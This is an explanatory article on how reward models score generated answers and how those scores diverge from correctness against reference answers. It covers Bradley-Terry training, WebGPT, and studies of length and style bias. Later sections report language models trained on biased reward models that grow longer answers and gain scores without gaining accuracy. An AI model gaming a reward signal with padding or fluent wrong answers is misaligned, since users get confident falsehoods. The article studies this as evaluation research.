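# Reward models for scoring generated answers, and how to check those scores against ground truth

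## Questions, reference answers and two kinds of score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would like the answer. It learns from human choices between pairs of answers. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, but anyone can also use them to rank several generated answers to the same question. The number does not measure whether an answer is true, so when a question has a known correct answer, the ranking needs a separate check, which has its own difficulties.

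Generative question answering means answering a question in freely written text. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) also describes extractive systems, which find the start and end of a passage in a document and return it as the answer. A generative model writes its own answer, so it can phrase the same fact in many ways, add an explanation nobody asked for, or state something that no document contains. The paper also distinguishes short-form questions, which ask for a precise fact ("What is the capital of California?"), from long-form ones, such as how a car engine works. Short-form answers are easier to check for correctness because the right answer is usually a name, a number or a date.

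Take the question "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" The ground truth, meaning what is in fact the correct answer, is 1989. A dataset of questions supplies a written answer to stand for the ground truth, and this is the reference answer; here it reads "1989". A candidate answer is a generated answer that awaits a score. Suppose that language models have produced five of them:

| | Candidate answer |
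|---|---|
| A | 1989. |
| B | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, after weeks of protests in East Germany. |
| C | The Berlin Wall fell in 1991, as the Soviet Union itself was breaking up. |
| D | 1989 or 1990 |
| E | 1991. |

A and B are right, C and E are wrong, and D hedges between the right year and a wrong one. A and E have the same length and differ only in the year. B and C are also close in length, at 13 and 14 words. The awkward comparison is between A and C, because A is correct but only a bare number, while C is a fluent wrong answer that includes a true remark about the Soviet Union.

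### The reference answer can be wrong

The reference answer to the Berlin question matches the ground truth, but some reference answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose reference answer was "K'iche'". The correct answer is Mestizos, so a model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

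How often this happens depends on the dataset. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) estimate it for EVOUNA, a public collection of answers by five systems, each marked for whether it agrees with the references. They drew 998 answers, and annotators labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts without seeing the references. By the weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were factually wrong. Agreement with a reference answer is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

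Cleaning the reference answers helps, but it leaves fewer questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. At one stage, they compared the sources behind 1,218 questions and dropped 145 of them, or about 12%: first 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, then 44 whose numerical answers varied between sources by more than 5%.

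### Would people prefer it, and is it correct?

A score can predict whether people would prefer an answer or record whether the answer is correct. The preferred answer is often also the correct one. For example, someone who asks how many grams are in a kilogram and gets "1,000" from one chatbot and "100" from another will prefer the correct reply because the mistake is obvious.

Readers can prefer an incorrect answer when they cannot see the mistake. Suppose a traveller asks when the last train leaves. One reply gives only the time, 23:14, while another gives 23:40, names the platform and recommends arriving early. The second reply looks more helpful, but a traveller who trusts it will miss the train, which leaves at 23:14.

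Unlike correctness, preference is also relative. A person who sees only C and E will probably like one better, though both are wrong. A and B are both right, but a reader may still prefer the bare year or the fuller sentence.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small comparison between human preference and correctness. Annotators compared pairs of conversations that ended in answers to the same question. In 39 of the 96 comparisons, they judged the two conversations equally good. In the other 57, their preference agreed with a language model's ranking by correctness 41 times (72%, confidence interval 59% to 82%). Because a model ranked the answers, some of the 16 disagreements may be the model's errors rather than the annotators'.

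Larger collections of votes show what else influences preferences. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from language models with web search, and they say explicitly that they do not treat the preferred answer as the "correct" one. Users tended to favour longer answers, though less than half as strongly for factual lookups. They also favoured answers with more citations. In a smaller sample, citations irrelevant to the claim beside them had nearly the same positive association with votes as supporting citations (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, but an irrelevant citation seems unlikely to make an answer more correct.

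People say they care about facts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people first reported what mattered to them in an AI response and then rated responses. Factuality scored 88.7 out of 100 for importance, just behind helpfulness. Yet of all the text features analysed, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer responses as more factual. The study did not check the facts, so this perception may have been partly accurate.

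*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect. Participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct after reading an explanation whose length the researchers varied. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A person who sincerely tries to choose on the basis of truth can therefore still pick C over A.

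### Why "correct" needs a written rule

Checking correctness requires an agreed rule, because two careful people can otherwise mark the same answer differently. This problem is older than language models. In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the first question-answering track at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Voorhees and Tice, in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation*, describe it as the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers rather than lists of documents.

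TREC systems submitted a string of text together with a document that had to support the answer. Suppose a system was asked when the Berlin Wall fell and returned "1989" with an article on Berlin nightclubs that never mentions the date. The year is right, but TREC assessors would label the answer "not supported". NIST's *QA Judgments* describes two ways to score such answers. Strict marking counted them as wrong, while lenient marking counted them as correct, so the same set of answers could have two accuracy figures even when nobody disputed the facts.

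According to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, assessors required units and did not allow distracting information, but they accepted an answer that its document supported even if the document was wrong. If a news article had misdated the fall of the Wall to 1991, candidate E with that article attached would have passed, even under strict marking. "Correct" here meant faithful to a document, which is reasonable to measure in a search system but is not the ground truth.

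The TREC-9 organisers planned an "exact answer" condition but abandoned it because they "could not come up with a reasonable definition of exact answer", according to NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics*. But by 2002, both tasks in the track required the answer and nothing more, as Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*.

Generated answers raise the same issues more often because they vary more. Kamalloo and colleagues examined 493 answers that human annotators accepted but whose text did not match any reference answer. About half meant the same thing as a reference answer in different words. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list or have many possible answers, 15% were more or less specific than the reference, and about 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. Different wording is easy to accept, but the other cases require decisions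 about what counts as correct.

**Underspecified answers.** If a question asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, "the late 1980s" is true but does not name a year. The grading prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) treats insufficient specificity as a fault. Kamalloo and colleagues were more generous in at least one case, counting "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. Extra detail is usually harmless, so "9 November 1989" is still a correct answer.

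Candidate B adds a true detail, the protests, and hardly any modern rule would penalize that. The rules differ on false detail. For example, "1989, the year after Gorbachev resigned" gives the right year for the Wall but makes a false claim about Gorbachev, who resigned in 1991. This answer passes under the grading prompt of Haas and colleagues, under which only the direct answer matters and anything else is ignored unless it contradicts the reference. It fails under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), where an answer that adds a false claim is incorrect. The rule used by Feng and colleagues is between these two. They call an answer correct if it answers the question without a material factual error, which their automatic grader defines as a false statement about the very thing asked.

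**Some questions have several valid answers.** Srivastava and Memon give the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" Charles X ruled until 2 August of that year and Louis-Philippe took the throne on 9 August, so if the reference lists only one of them, the other correct answer would be marked wrong. Open-ended questions are harder to score because no list of references can be complete. The grading prompt in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) requires the response to match the reference in meaning if the question has one definitive answer. If it has several, the grader also checks the response against a context passage.

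Some questions, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Japan?", have answers that change over time. A reference answer that was right when someone wrote it can become outdated and cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Feng and colleagues show a case in which a model-based grader gave a correct answer zero because the references were out of date. Either the marking rule has to specify a date, or someone has to keep the references current.

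**Numbers.** Haas and colleagues attached an accepted range to each numerical reference where approximation made sense. Small counts must be exact, medium quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 passes. When they introduced the ranges, the headline score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. Percentage margins don't suit years, because 1% either side of 1989 would accept every year from 1970 to 2008, including candidate E's 1991.

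### The rule for the Berlin question

An answer to the Berlin question is correct if it commits to a single year and that year is 1989. Other detail doesn't matter unless it contradicts the year.

A and B pass. C and E fail because they commit to the wrong year, and D fails because it does not commit to one, even though it contains the right year. Without the requirement to commit, a model could list every year from 1985 to 1995 and pass. Haas and colleagues adopted a similar requirement for this reason. Their prompt allows doubt ("probably 1989, but I would check") as long as the answer settles on one candidate. They give an answer like D a third mark, "not attempted". Feng and colleagues' grader starts such an answer at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two marks available, D counts as incorrect.

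Four kinds of tool can score the candidates:

- A **reward model** gives a question and answer one number that predicts human preference.
- A **judge** is a general language model that someone prompts to assess answers, with or without the reference answer.
- A **verifier** is a program or trained model that decides whether a candidate agrees with the reference answer.
- A **text rule** compares the characters or words of a candidate with those of the reference, and is the simplest kind of verifier.

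Each can misjudge the five candidates differently. A text rule that searches for "1989" anywhere in the answer accepts D. A judge without the reference has to rely on what it learned about the Berlin Wall in training. A reward model normally receives only the question and the answer, not the reference or the marking rule, so it could score C higher than A.

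## How a reward model scores and ranks answers

To build a reward model, a developer attaches a small scoring layer to a language model and trains the model on pairs of answers that people have compared, until the answers people chose tend to get the higher scores. The reward model can score any answer to any question, including answers that nobody has compared.

### From preference pairs to a score

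A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label marking the one someone preferred. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers collected summaries of Reddit posts from several versions of their model and from human writers, then asked people to pick the better of two. Later work on question answering followed this method. Some developers now have a language model choose instead, in which case the reward model's scores predict the language model's choices rather than a person's.

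A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each one, called a hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. Its last layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that layer with a scoring layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as using only the score at the final token, because by then the model has processed the whole question and answer.

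The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually write each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

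P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the question, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score for answer y to question x. The vertical bar means "given", and e is a constant, about 2.718. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

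Suppose a reward model gives the five Berlin answers the scores below. The scores are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them using the formula.

| | Candidate answer | Correct? | Invented score | Chance of being preferred to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, after weeks of protests in East Germany. | Yes | 2.0 | 82% |
| C | The Berlin Wall fell in 1991, as the Soviet Union itself was breaking up. | No | 1.2 | 67% |
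| E | 1991. | No | 0.6 | 52% |
| A | 1989. | Yes | 0.5 | – |
| D | 1989 or 1990 | No | −0.4 | 29% |

C scores 0.7 points higher than A, and σ(0.7) is 0.67. The model therefore gives C a 67% chance of being preferred to A, even though C has the wrong year.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss, a number that training tries to reduce, is for one pair:

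Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the answer the person chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If A and C formed a training pair with the scores above and the rater chose A, the model would have given that choice a probability of 33%, for a loss of 1.10. If the rater chose C, the loss would be 0.40. Either way, the next training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the push is twice as strong in the first case because the model's prediction was further off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

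The training loss has no term for correctness, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' choices. If most raters choose a certain kind of answer, training raises the scores of similar answers, whether or not they are correct.

Developers commonly train on each pair only once, to keep the model from memorising the pairs, although *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that further passes can help. The trained model scores an answer in a single pass over the question and that answer. It writes no text and needs no second answer for comparison, so scoring the five Berlin candidates takes five short passes.

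### WebGPT and the move to question answering

Reward models came to question answering in 2021 with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up answers on the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and it then wrote an answer from those quotes. The paper calls the quoted passages "references", but they are web sources that support an answer, not the reference answers in a dataset.

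Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of them was why society decided that certain words are "bad", which can't be answered with a single fact such as a date. People first demonstrated the browsing about 6,000 times so that the model could imitate them. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. About 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the final reward models, and the rest were used for testing.

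A comparison took about ten minutes. Raters judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and finished with an overall choice. The instructions asked them to weigh roughly these points, the most important first:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether its citations have errors
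5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which can matter more in extreme cases.

Under these instructions, A should beat C because a rater who checks the sources will find no support for 1991. B should beat A because its mention of the protests in East Germany counts as helpful extra information. "Supported" meant backed by a reliable source or common knowledge, and raters did not have to do their own research. An answer that repeated a mistake from a source that looked reliable could therefore win.

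Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the raters' overall choice between two answers. They merged "much better" with "better" and treated a tie as a 50% chance that each answer was preferred. They also tried training the model to predict some of the raters' other judgements, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The choices were noisy, since two raters agreed only about 73% of the time. They also came from a small group: 56 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and the five busiest did about half the work.

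WebGPT used its reward model mainly for best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. The largest WebGPT model generated 64 answers per question, and people preferred the highest-scoring one to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues then compared the selected answers with human-written answers, counting ties as half. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the browsing 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit test only, the researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters, who got only brief instructions. They consider the 56% more meaningful, partly because raters could check both answers against sources and partly because many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort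 replies.

Both percentages measure preference. The researchers measured truth with TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. Human graders judged 75% of the best model's answers true, and 54% both true and informative. One question was whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. WebGPT answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and the reward model had ranked that answer first of 64. The TruthfulQA questions were unlike those in the reward model's training data, which may explain part of the failure, but a user who scores short factual answers with such a model is also applying it to questions unlike its training data.

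### Reward models for "QA model evaluation"

OpenAI released its comparisons, and other developers trained models on them. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, published a family of small reward models, several of them based on DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The first large version, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large*, appeared in January 2023, and *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* followed in February. OpenAssistant's documentation page, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists "QA model evaluation" first among the uses. Its sample code passes the model a question and an answer and prints one number.

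The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the preferred answer in pairs held back from training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Version | WebGPT answers | Summaries | Synthetic pairs | Anthropic chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large version | 61.13% | 72.23% | 99.94% | 55.62% |
| Second large version | 61.57% | 71.47% | 99.88% | 69.25% |

The 99.94% score on the synthetic pairs is the least informative. OpenAssistant warns that these pairs, which language models generated, probably have a surface pattern that makes the better answer trivial to pick out. A model could get that score by learning the pattern, without learning anything about good answers.

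On WebGPT, the set closest to question answering, the first version disagreed with the human choice almost four times in ten. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human choices, since the raters often disagreed with each other. On Anthropic's data, in the last column, the first version did little better than guessing, having not trained on that data. The second version, which had, scored almost 14 points higher. Accuracy on one set of pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, and none of the four sets consists of short factual answers like those about the Berlin Wall.

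### Pairs built from stated principles

A label on an ordinary preference pair does not record why the rater chose one answer. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, built pairs for which the reason is known in advance. They started from questions and votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and from a search dataset, and used ChatGPT to write further answers. Each principle gives a recipe for pairs:

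| Principle | Answer that should win | Answer that should lose |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | One with more votes from users | One with fewer votes |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer with relevant passages to draw on | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | An answer with its facts intact | A fluent answer with corrupted but believable facts |
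| Relevant grounding | ChatGPT's answer from relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer from irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either |

The truthfulness recipe produces pairs much like B and C. ChatGPT splits an answer into separate claims, falsifies them, and joins them back into smooth prose. Rosset and colleagues tested whether people would choose as intended. Human annotators preferred ChatGPT's ordinary answer to the corrupted one 72% of the time, and the top-voted human answer to the corrupted one only 61% of the time. GPT-4, prompted to do the same task, made the intended choice 90% and 87% of the time, respectively. The annotators' instructions listed truthfulness among the qualities to consider, so these results are direct evidence that people choose fluent false answers in a good share of comparisons.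 The researchers dropped any type of pair on which people made the intended choice less than 70% of the time.

The resulting model has about 220 million parameters (adjustable weights), which is very small for a language model. On 500 difficult research questions, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 declared a tie in 8.9% of cases, which may account for this slight lead. The training pairs made a much larger difference, since a model of the same size trained only on votes agreed with the annotators just 38.3% of the time, worse than chance. On the WebGPT comparisons, however, the full model reached only 58.1%, slightly above the 56.7% achieved by always picking the longer answer.

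Small reward models can compete with much larger language models at ranking answers. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a reward model with 8 billion parameters chose the preferred answer in 69.97% of pairs. A general language model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank the answers, did so in 69.77%. The reward model's rankings were also far more consistent when the wording of the request changed (58% against 16%).

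### How to read the scores

Only the difference between two scores on the same question has a defined meaning. If the reward model added 10 points to all five Berlin answers, C would score 11.2 and A 10.5, but the gap would still be 0.7 and the probability still 67%. The training loss would not change either, so training does not determine the zero point. A single score, such as D's negative score or B's 2.0, therefore does not show whether an answer is good or bad.

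A score is also not the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning on its own, and that turning scores into reliable probabilities takes a further calibration step. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that this lack of probabilistic meaning also makes it hard to set a cutoff for acceptable answers. With the Berlin scores, a cutoff of 1.0 accepts B and C but rejects A, and a cutoff low enough to accept A also accepts C and E.

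The arbitrary amount can differ from question to question. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) writes it as C(x), a constant that depends on the question x and that training does not determine. If the best answer to a question about the chemical symbol for gold scored 0.3, that would not make it worse than answer C, which scored 1.2 as an answer to a different question.

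If two chatbots answer different sets of questions, a lead in average score may come entirely from the constants added to each question's scores. If both answer the same questions and one reward model scores them all, the constants cancel when you subtract one average from the other. The result can still mislead. For example, a chatbot that leads by 3 points on one question and trails by 1 point on each of two others has the higher average, but the model predicts that people would prefer the other chatbot's answers on those two.

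**Comparisons between reward models.** Two reward models can add different constants to their scores for the same question, so a 2.0 from one is not comparable with a 2.0 from the other. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the median or minimum across several models meaningless. They add a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. If the models are already trained, subtracting each model's average score over the same candidates before combining the scores removes the constant but not a difference in scale.

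The meaning of a score gap depends on the loss used to train the reward model, and some models do not use the Bradley-Terry loss. Rosset and colleagues used a margin loss, which falls to zero once the better answer scores higher by a set amount. A gap of 0.7 from their model therefore does not translate into a 67% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, as it would under Bradley-Terry.

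Reward models with the same design and nearly equal accuracy can rank answers differently, because their rankings depend partly on chance in training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. The models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

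Comparisons across questions are possible in principle. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that nothing in the theory requires both answers in a pair to address the same question. If raters also judged whether a good answer about Berlin was better than a good answer about gold, training would give the scores for both questions a common zero point, but the usual datasets contain no such pairs. Another option is to train on labels of "correct" and "incorrect" instead of preferences. Lambert calls the result an outcome reward model, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

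### Ranking the Berlin answers

Best-of-n selection with all five candidates keeps B, which is correct. If the language model had not generated B, the same procedure would have kept C. The quality of the result therefore depends on the available answers as well as their scores.

The five candidates form six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The scores put four of these pairs in the right order, but A scores below both C and E. E leads A by only 0.1, so this reward model gives 1989 and 1991 almost the same score when the answer is only the year.

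*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports the same kind of overlap in real scores for generated solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers. The overlap between correct and incorrect solutions was substantial, and a fair number of correct solutions scored below incorrect ones to the same problem. To build a clean test set, the researchers kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. Of the Berlin pairs, only B against D would meet that standard.

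A reward model cannot correct such errors by checking the reference answer, because that answer is never an input. WebGPT's reward model received the quoted web passages along with each answer, and the model of Rosset and colleagues can also take evidence passages, but neither receives the dataset's answer. Any information a reward model uses about 1989 has to come from its training or from passages like these. Changing the reference answer from "1989" to "1991" would leave all five scores the same.

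## Why a long explanation can outscore a correct short answer

In the invented scores for the Berlin question, C, a fluent answer with the wrong year, scores 0.7 points higher than A, the bare "1989". Real reward models sometimes make the same mistake. A common cause is length bias, where an answer's length affects its score even though its correctness stays the same. Early studies mostly found a bias towards long answers, but some newer reward models are biased towards short ones.

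### Why length is easier to learn than truth

The bias toward longer answers starts with the raters, who often choose the fuller of two answers. They often have good reason to, because the fuller answer tells them more. But the labels don't record why a rater chose an answer, so a choice made for the extra information looks the same as one made for the length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length bias in reward models, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted how often the preferred answer was also the longer one. The figure was 55.7% for the WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% for technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% for a set of chatbot conversations with machine-generated answers. Even modest majorities like these can have a large effect on the scores. Suppose a reward model could detect only which answer was longer. To minimise its loss on the WebGPT pairs, it would score the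 longer answer 0.23 points higher, because σ(0.23) is 0.557. Length would completely determine its scores, even though the model would agree with the raters only 55.7% of the time.

Truth is harder to learn than length from the same pairs. Almost every pair differs in length, whatever the question, while C contains no sign that it is wrong. To give C a lower score, a reward model must have learned that the Wall fell in 1989, and that fact doesn't help it judge answers about the chemical symbol for gold.

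Length is also easy for the scoring layer to use, because a weighted sum works best with information that the hidden state stores in a simple form. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of concise answers from that of padded ones. This gave a single direction that accounted for most of the length effect in four of the five reward models they tested.

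More preference pairs of the same kind will not necessarily solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different scoring rules can fit the same human choices, however large the dataset. If the longer answer in every pair were also the more accurate one, a rule that rewarded length would fit the choices as well as a rule that rewarded accuracy. Real data is less extreme, but length does carry some information about quality and tends to occur with other surface features. Its effect is therefore hard to isolate, and a penalty on length can shift the bias to something else, such as a confident tone.

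### Useful length and padding

Compare candidate B with a padded version of A:

- The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, after weeks of protests in East Germany.
- To answer your question, the year the Berlin Wall fell was indeed 1989.

B and the padded version each have 13 words, and both are correct. B adds a fact about the protests, so a reader could reasonably prefer it to the bare year. The padded version adds no information beyond the question and "1989". Some readers may like a full sentence, but if a reward model scores the padded version well above A, the extra points are not for added information.

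Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, define a minimal sufficient answer as the shortest one that is correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They wrote such answers for 304 prompts, including 126 short factual questions that a word or short phrase can answer. They measure verbosity as the number of characters a chatbot writes beyond that minimum. By this measure, everything in B except the year is excess, including the true detail about the protests. The measure does not separate useful additions from empty ones, so it suits questions for which almost everyone wants a short answer.

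According to Borisov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues try to make that separation for language models used as judges. They split an answer's appeal into a part that does not depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer carries. They argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If the same holds for reward models, some of what looks like length bias is a preference for information, and correcting for all of the apparent bias would also penalize B for being informative.

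People often prefer short answers when a request is simple, according to research cited by Borisov and colleagues, but the WebGPT answers were explanations that averaged 169 tokens. A reward model trained on those answers can score long answers higher even on questions like the Berlin one, where the original raters might not have preferred them.

A longer answer is also no more likely to be correct. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared correct and incorrect solutions from a range of reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. For nearly all of them, the incorrect solutions tended to be longer. The pattern held well below the maximum length, so it cannot be explained only by long solutions being cut off. The length may not cause the errors, since hard problems may produce both long working and mistakes. Even so, a reward model that favoured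 length would tend to favour the incorrect solutions in such a collection.

### How much of the WebGPT score was length

Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on each of their three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The model trained on the WebGPT dataset matched the human choice in 61.5% of test pairs, 5.8 percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer.

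They then scored sets of eight answers to the same question and calculated the correlation between score and length. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means the score rises in exact proportion to each increase in length. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for the chatbot conversations and 0.55 for Stack Exchange. This is compatible with the raters' much weaker preference for length, because the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, not how well they predict people's choices.

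The correlation could be harmless if the longer answers were better. Singhal and colleagues tested what the reward model encouraged by using it to train a language model in the standard way. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 and the average score rose by 0.82.

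To see how much of this rise came from length, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% for the chatbot conversations and 53% for Stack Exchange.

The weakness of the 2% figure is that the WebGPT answers were so much longer after training that few bands contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a stronger penalty for departing from the original language model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller (0.20).

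In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything about an answer except its length. For WebGPT questions it was:

Reward = 1 − |length in tokens / 156 − 1|

The formula scores an answer only by its length. An answer of 156 tokens gets 1, the highest possible reward, one of 78 tokens gets 0.5, and one of 5 tokens gets 0.03. A language model trained on this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while one trained with the real reward model won 58%. On the other two datasets, the model trained on the formula did slightly better, winning 59% against 58% for Stack Exchange and 64% against 63% for the conversations.

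Simulated raters built on OpenAI's language models made the comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues note that these raters may favour length. But that cannot fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average length of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The model trained on the formula wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won more often. Training for length apparently changed the answers in other ways too, perhaps by making them more descriptive. The result is evidence that the reward model added little to a crude rule, but it does not show that the raters only counted words.

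### "Easy" training pairs

Singhal and colleagues examined individual training pairs to find out how a 55.7% majority in the data led to a correlation of 0.72. They trained the reward model for several passes over the data. After every pass except the first, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each pair. The average of a pair's differences shows how confidently the model ranked it.

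For most pairs, the chosen answer's average lead was close to zero, so the reward model had barely learned to tell the two answers apart. On a small number of "easy" pairs, the chosen answer had a large lead, and it was usually the longer answer. The reward model also ranked some pairs confidently but wrongly, nearly always by favouring a longer answer over the shorter one the rater had chosen. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

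A small overall majority for longer answers can hide a strong preference for length in some of the pairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer answer wins 51.3% of the time in 900 of 1,000 pairs, where the reasons for the raters' choices are hard to detect, and 95% of the time in the other 100. The longer answer then wins 55.7% of all the pairs, as in the WebGPT data. If the reward model learns little from the 900 difficult pairs, it learns mostly from the 100 in which raters nearly always chose the longer answer, and it then applies that preference for length to every answer it scores.

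Uneven data is probably not the only cause, because the correlation on the chatbot conversations was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the pairs by length.

### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

Singhal and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies correctness and style separately. For its chat questions, the language model GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and human annotators checked both. Each answer appeared in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The concise chat answers averaged 40 tokens, while the detailed and formatted ones averaged between 351 and 489.

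In the hard setting, the correct answer always had the plainer style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model of the time, chose it in only 46.6% of comparisons, worse than guessing. This figure also covers code, mathematics and safety questions. In a third of the style combinations, both answers are detailed and differ mainly in formatting. The figure therefore measures style bias in general, of which length is a large part.

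One of their examples is close to the comparison between A and C. The question concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, in which a system is in a combination of states until someone observes it. Another reward model gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence that says the cat illustrates superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
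| The wrong sentence plus a remark about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | No | 4.66 |

Replacing the key word with a wrong one lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a true but irrelevant general remark to the wrong answer raised the score by 0.19, which put the long wrong answer above the short correct one. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, but C's comment about the Soviet Union might work the same way.

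In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) used problems with much shorter correct answers. They changed the final question in school math problems so that the text already contained the answer. In one problem, a large pizza has 16 slices, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Chatbots often calculated anyway. On the pizza problem, a Llama model added up all the slices in the order and answered 48.

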